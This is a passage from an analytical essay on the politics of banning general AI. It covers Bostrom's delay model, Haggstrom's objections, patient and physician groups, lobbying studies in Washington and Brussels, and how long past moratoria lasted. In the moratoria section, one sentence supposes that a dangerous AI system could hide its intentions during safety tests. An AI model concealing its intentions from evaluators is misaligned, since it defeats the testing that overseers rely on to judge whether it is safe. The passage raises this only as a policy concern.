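(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

After that point, waiting another year would lose more to ordinary deaths than it would save through safety work. The table uses an initial risk of 50 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, so *r* is about 0.105. The 40-year row gives Bostrom's own waiting time, and the other rows apply his formula to different people.

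| Person | Years left without superintelligence | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously ill | 5 | None | 50% |
| Average | 40 | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Young and healthy | 60 | 12.7 years | 13% |
| Average, if narrow tools doubled the years left | 80 | 15.3 years | 10% |

The seriously ill patient should accept a 50% risk that everyone dies, while a healthy young person should want to wait more than 12 years. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and suggests that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch. The last row puts numbers on the lesson from stem-cell research that better treatment from permitted tools makes people more willing to wait. Bostrom agrees that a breakthrough in such treatment could justify a much longer delay, but he does not estimate how likely one is. He expects clinical trials to slow any medical gains from systems just short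 of general AI.

The answers also depend heavily on how much people value distant years. In the basic model, if safety work cuts a 50 per cent risk by only 1 per cent a year, the best choice is to launch immediately. With a 3 per cent yearly discount on future life, the best choice is to wait 29 years.

Bostrom tentatively advises moving quickly towards the ability to build superintelligence, then perhaps pausing briefly before using it widely so that safety researchers could test the real system. He does not claim that any policy follows from his models. A ban on general AI would stop developers before they had such a system to test. Bostrom also worries that a temporary moratorium might become permanent.

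In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that the paper ignores future generations, who would never live if humanity went extinct. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of everyone's death in exchange for very long lives, and he wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone takes such a risk. One commenter on the forum added that the calculation leaves out other things people want, such as happy lives for their children or a world that doesn't end.

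Bostrom replied that his narrow focus is only one part of a more plausible moral view, not the correct view by itself. He added that people also love their parents, which favours an earlier launch. His reply is fair, but it doesn't answer the point about consent, because nobody could opt out of superintelligence the way a patient can refuse surgery. Bostrom's argument may still be politically useful to those who want the ban lifted, since voters tend to think about their own families before distant generations. It reached the industry quickly. In February, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, relayed it to the readers of his newsletter in *Import AI 445*.

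### Where patients and doctors stand

No patient organisation appears to have taken a public position on a ban on general AI. Campaigns about AI on behalf of patients or families have concerned more immediate problems. MomsRising's *Quick signature* (2026) asks Congress to stop federal agencies from using AI to remove people from health coverage. *Regulate AI in Healthcare*, a petition from the digital-rights group Fight for the Future, seeks protection from harmful uses of AI in medical care. Both ask for more restrictions on AI but don't address general AI.

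In 2023 a group of physicians and public-health experts went further and called for a moratorium on self-improving general AI, according to *AI may pose ‘existential threat,’ physicians warn in BMJ* in Becker's Hospital Review. *Physicians For AI Safety* (Deaton, 2026) describes a group of that name, launched in September 2026, that ranks preventing severe harm from AI alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The group's statement does not endorse a ban. Still, the American Medical Association supported the stem-cell campaigners, while a patients' campaign for general AI would meet opposition from doctors who consider the technology a threat to health.

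The disease charities have understandably been silent while no ban is in force. They might be slow to act even under a ban, because Fernandez and Rodrik's point about unknown gainers applies: nobody can say which patients general AI would save. Stem-cell research was expected to yield treatments for particular diseases, so the diabetes and Parkinson's charities knew why they should pay for a campaign. General AI might help with every disease at once, so each charity could reasonably leave the campaign to the others.

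That would change if a ban interrupted work on a treatment that patients could already name. A charity for one disease might learn that a prohibited model had found a promising drug, and that researchers could not finish developing the drug without the model. The charity would then have members with a clear grievance and staff to organise them, and AI companies would be eager to pay for its advertisements.

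## What larger studies show about who wins

Lobbying that achieves nothing is easily forgotten, so famous cases like the fights over chips, crude oil and stem cells can't show how often campaigns succeed. Several political scientists have tried to measure this with samples that include the failures.

### Ninety-eight issues in Washington

For *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2008) drew a random sample of lobbying organisations from official disclosure reports, weighted towards the most active. They asked a lobbyist at each organisation what they had worked on most recently. This gave them 98 issues, from trade with China to the fees of social workers in nursing homes. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002, and followed each issue for four years.

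| Result | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 68 issues | 58 issues |
| Modest change | 13 issues | 13 issues |
| Significant change | 17 issues | 27 issues |

The existing rule survived on 59 per cent of the issues. When policy did change, it usually changed a lot. Policy changed on 30 of the 98 issues in the first two years, but on only 10 of the remaining 68 in the next two. A ban on general AI might also be safer once it had outlasted its first Congress, although the slowdown is partly because the easiest changes happen first. Opponents of the ban would probably keep lobbying, since lobbyists worked on 62 of the issues for at least six years.

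The side with more money won only about half the time: 52 per cent when measured by lobbying spending and 47 per cent when measured by donations to election campaigns. Telephone companies, for instance, failed to get rid of a 3 per cent phone tax that dated from the Spanish-American War, even though they had money, nearly 100 allied groups and no organised opponents. In 2000 all but two of the House members who voted supported repeal, but the Senate ran out of time. By the next Congress the budget surplus had gone, and repeal no longer had a chance.

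Baumgartner and colleagues partly attribute the weak link between money and success to how coalitions form. Rich groups often work with poor ones, which then share their victories and defeats, and a rich group that pushes for change tends to provoke other rich groups to resist. Only 19 of the 98 issues had a large gap in resources between the two sides. The existing rule survived on six of the seven issues where its defenders were much richer. Challengers got a change on five of the twelve issues where they were much richer, or 42 per cent, which is almost exactly the rate for all 98 issues.

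These groups of seven and twelve are tiny, but money also had a modest effect in a statistical model of the whole sample. Challengers' chance of some success within two years rose from 17 per cent when they were poorly resourced compared with their opponents to 32 per cent when they were well resourced. Defenders' chance of keeping the rule rose from 76 to 94 per cent. Both effects faded by the fourth year.

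The president mattered far more. Defenders of an existing rule had an 88 per cent chance of keeping it for two years if the administration did not oppose them, and 29 per cent if it did. Challengers' chances fell from 24 to 6 per cent when the administration defended the rule. Nvidia's experience with export controls fits this pattern well. For a ban on general AI, the next presidential election could matter more than either side's lobbying budget.

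In the study, business beat labour unions on nine of the eleven issues where they were opposed, but beat coalitions of citizen groups and their allies on only nine of sixteen. Safety groups may therefore be more useful than unions in defending a ban, if such small numbers can be trusted. New ways of seeing a problem very rarely took hold, and did so even partly on just four issues over the period of the study. Companies that wanted voters to see general AI as a source of cures instead of a danger would probably need many years or a shocking event.

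The 59 per cent survival rate is an unreliable guide to a ban's prospects. Most of the rules in the sample were old, and Baumgartner and colleagues point out that such rules already reflect the earlier victories of well-organised groups. Bankers, for example, don't need to win every new fight over student loans if the existing system suits them. A new ban on general AI, by contrast, would be a rule that some of the richest companies in the world had just failed to stop, so they would have more reason than usual to try again. The study also counts any change to a rule, including one that makes it stricter. And the findings show more about what doesn't decide a contest than about what does, which is why Yackee (2010), reviewing the book, wanted to know more about the causes of change.

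### The rich, the average and the organised

In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Gilens and Page asked whose wishes the US government follows. They took 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked the public about between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether each happened within four years. For each proposal, they estimated support among people in the middle of the income range and among people richer than 90 per cent of the population. They also recorded which major interest groups were for or against it.

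They then estimated the effect of each group's views while holding the others neutral:

| Whose support varies | Chance of adoption when support is low | Chance of adoption when support is high |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | About 30% | About 30% |
| Affluent citizens | 18% | 45% |
| Interest groups | 16% | 47% |

On these figures, the views of average citizens made almost no difference. Gilens and Page also found that business groups had substantial influence, while groups with a mass membership had little or none. Olson's theory of collective action would predict this difference.

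Newspapers reported that America was an oligarchy, a word Gilens and Page had not used for their result. Bashir (2015) then showed that their method could easily miss the influence of ordinary people. Average and affluent citizens usually want the same things (their views had a correlation of 0.78, where 1 would be perfect agreement), so there is little evidence to separate their effects. Bashir simulated data in which average citizens had slightly more than half as much influence as affluent ones. In over 20 per cent of his trials, Gilens and Page's method estimated the influence of average citizens at practically zero.

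Bashir also found that when the two groups disagreed, each got its way about equally often. This is weaker evidence of popular power than it seems, because average citizens more often wanted no change, which is the usual result. Gilens's list of publications (2023) includes replies to his critics from 2015 and 2016, so the argument continued after Bashir's article.

Gilens and Page probably went too far in concluding that average citizens have no influence, and nobody seems to have measured how much they do have. Bashir's simulations do little to weaken Gilens and Page's finding about interest groups. But the views of average citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups together explain only about 7 per cent of the variation in what the government did, so other factors must matter a lot.

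Their evidence that policy is hard to change does not depend on the disputed method. Even when 80 per cent of the public wanted a change, it happened only 43 per cent of the time. Changes that affluent people and interest groups both strongly supported passed only 56 per cent of the time. A public that wanted a general-AI ban might therefore wait years for one. Once the ban was law, the same public would want Congress to leave it in place, which Congress is more likely to do than to pass a ban.

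### Why business often loses in Brussels

The results from Europe look very different. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, studied 70 laws that the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed between 2008 and 2010. They interviewed the officials responsible and identified 112 disputed issues. The officials placed each group's preferred outcome on a scale from 0 to 100, along with the final result and what would have happened without a new law. A group's success is the distance the law moved policy towards what it wanted:

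success = distance from its goal without the law − distance from its goal with the law

In a dispute over noisy car tyres, manufacturers wanted no tighter limits. That was also what would happen without a law, so the manufacturers' position and the no-law outcome were both at 0. Environmental groups were at 100, and the result was at 75. The environmental groups therefore scored 100 − 25 = 75, and the manufacturers scored 0 − 75 = −75.

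Across all the issues, 65 per cent of citizen groups gained and 12 per cent lost, while 39 per cent of business groups and firms gained and 44 per cent lost. Business did about as well as citizen groups when there was little conflict between interest groups, or when the European Parliament was only consulted. It did much worse when many groups were in conflict or the Parliament had full powers.

Much of this is because the Commission mostly proposes new regulation and avoids proposals that are likely to fail. Of the 109 it made in 2010 under the ordinary procedure, only three had lapsed or been withdrawn by the time of the study. Companies that liked the lack of regulation were therefore defending a status quo that was about to end. Dür and colleagues measured success and not influence, so the companies' scores might have been even worse if they hadn't lobbied. The sample also consisted mainly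 of proposals that had appeared in the press, and companies may do better on matters that get no coverage. A later book from the same project, *The Political Influence of Business in the European Union* by Dür, Marshall and Bernhagen, concluded more cautiously that business was no more influential than other interests.

After a European ban on general AI, the two sides would switch positions, with AI companies seeking a new law and citizen groups defending the existing one. The companies would first have to persuade the Commission to propose a repeal. The ban would probably be very safe if the Commission refused, but the record of its other proposals suggests that the ban's defenders would have great difficulty stopping a repeal it agreed to propose. In both Washington and Brussels, the support of a government body with the power to act seems to matter more than the size of the lobby, and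 that body can change sides.

### Legitimacy and attention

Gunnar Trumbull, a political scientist at Harvard Business School, offers a reason why groups that are hard to organise win as often as they do. In *Strength in Numbers* (2012), he argues that officials and voters distrust Olson's small groups because they obviously want something for themselves, while people who speak for a broad public are more believable. Trumbull finds that many policies that favoured consumers had "legitimacy coalitions" behind them, which join a group representing the broad public to a more powerful partner in industry or government.

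In one of the issues Baumgartner and colleagues followed, for example, AIDS activists wanted to let manufacturers supply cheap copies of patented drugs to Africa. One of their groups, ACT UP, had no lobbyists and, by its own account, no paid staff. Their main opponent was the drug industry's trade association, one of the strongest lobbies in Washington. Congress dropped the measure, but President Bill Clinton agreed with the activists and put it into effect by executive order.

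Trumbull's theory can't be used to predict which side would win a fight over general AI, because companies can also find partners with a good cause. The telephone companies recruited consumer groups for their tax campaign, and one campaigner said they had to "put a human face on this". AI developers would look for patients to join their campaign. Many voters would already find safety groups credible, and those groups would need an ally in government more than they would need another company.

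Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) examines the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, a subject that bores most voters. Managers usually got the rules they wanted. Politicians had nothing to gain from learning the subject, so they relied on the managers' expertise, as journalists largely did. But when voters pay attention to an issue, politicians can win votes by opposing business, and expertise and private access count for less.

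The larger studies support this only in part. The European finding that business loses more when conflict is high fits Culpepper's argument well. Dür and colleagues found no link between press coverage and success, but they estimated one effect for all groups together, so a benefit to citizen groups could have cancelled out a harm to companies. In the American sample, policy changed on 19 of the 34 issues that got the most attention from the press and government (56 per cent), and on 21 of the other 64 (33 per cent). Baumgartner and colleagues compared four levels of attention and did not find a statistically significant relationship. Attention may also rise because policy is already about to change. If attention does make change more likely, it would help those who want to pass a ban, but it might later endanger the ban.

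How much voters seem to care about AI depends on how pollsters ask. In the 2026 polls, most Republican voters favoured government testing of powerful models, but hardly any voters named AI as the most important issue. People asked about testing say whether they like an idea the pollster has already mentioned. Asking them to name the most important issue measures what they think of unprompted, but it allows only one answer and so misses everyone who ranks AI second or third.

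None of the polls asked about a ban on general AI, which, unlike testing, would take something away from people. They suggest that most voters would approve of strict rules but few would follow a repeal bill through a committee. Companies would have good reason to prefer amending the definition of a narrow tool to scrapping the whole ban, because the amendment would probably be quiet, in Culpepper's terms, and the repeal loud.

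### How long moratoria last

In 2023 a critic of proposals to pause AI divided past technology moratoria into those that governments or scientists soon lifted and those that became indefinite. The critic's examples need some correction.

| Moratorium | Critic's category | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA (splicing genes from different organisms), 1974 | Soon lifted | Scientists stopped some experiments voluntarily and agreed seven months later to resume most of them under safety rules |
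| Genetic screening, 2013 | Soon lifted | The US Food and Drug Administration told one company, 23andMe, to stop selling health reports, and let it resume in stages from 2015 |
| Gain-of-function research (which can make viruses more dangerous), 2014 | Soon lifted | The US government withheld funds for three years; Trump ordered a new halt to some of the research in 2025 |
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | Indefinite | The pause collapsed in 1961; the 1963 treaty was a new agreement that allowed tests underground |
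| Human cloning | Indefinite | Many countries ban it, but the United States has no federal law against it |
| Editing genes that children inherit | Indefinite | Many countries ban it; in the United States, Congress has blocked trials since 2015 with a clause that it renews each year |

The critic also cited Germany, which shut its oldest nuclear reactors for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and eventually closed all its reactors. This case does show that a short pause can grow. But Germany had already decided in 2002 to phase out nuclear power and had only recently postponed the phase-out, so the pause restored an old policy.

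The argument that an AI pause might also last does not depend on the list. A government that wanted proof of safety before it lifted the pause might never get it, because a dangerous system could hide its intentions during tests. Chips and methods would improve during the pause, so developers could make a sudden leap when it ended, and each year of delay would make ending it more frightening. People might also defend the pause to protect their jobs. The critic estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance of legal limits that have no fixed end and delay advanced AI by more than ten years.

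The same critic thought such a pause would be very hard to enforce. If the price of computing halves every two to three years, a ban that made hardware ten times as expensive would lose that effect in seven to ten years. Any country that defied the pause could become enormously rich. The critic concluded that only something like a worldwide police state could keep a pause going for more than a few decades, and that governments should prefer licences and compulsory insurance.

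Some who replied thought this was the wrong target. One argued that a pause could do most of its good without lasting forever, and that people would give up the pause long before they accepted a police state. Another wanted lasting restrictions that still let researchers show particular systems to be safe, much as a nuclear test ban allows laboratory work.

A third thought a worldwide pause was practically impossible. If ten governments had to agree and each had a 20 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that all ten would is about one in ten million. Somebody soon pointed out that this calculation treats the governments' decisions as independent. They would be looking at the same evidence about the same danger, and if they all reacted identically, the chance would be 20 per cent. The true chance is somewhere between those two figures, and the history of other moratoria can't narrow the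 range much.

Three of the six moratoria became indefinite, which gives a 95 per cent margin of error for the underlying rate of 12 to 88 per cent. The 1958 test pause belongs with those that did not become indefinite, and moving it there changes the range to 4 to 78 per cent. Both ranges assume that the six were drawn at random from all moratoria, but the critic picked them knowing how they had turned out, and a pause that ended quietly after a few months is less likely to come to mind than one that people still argue about.

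Much less money was also at stake in those cases. The biologists who stopped work in 1974 gave up some months of experiments, and almost no biotechnology industry existed to object. Hardly anyone expects to earn much from cloning people. Moratoriums that nobody had much reason to fight are weak evidence about one that would deprive several of the world's largest companies of most of their expected growth.

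Finally, how a ban is sorted depends on when the list is made. In 2005 the American ban on crude oil exports was 30 years old and faced little opposition. Anyone making a list that year would have called it indefinite, but it ended in 2015.
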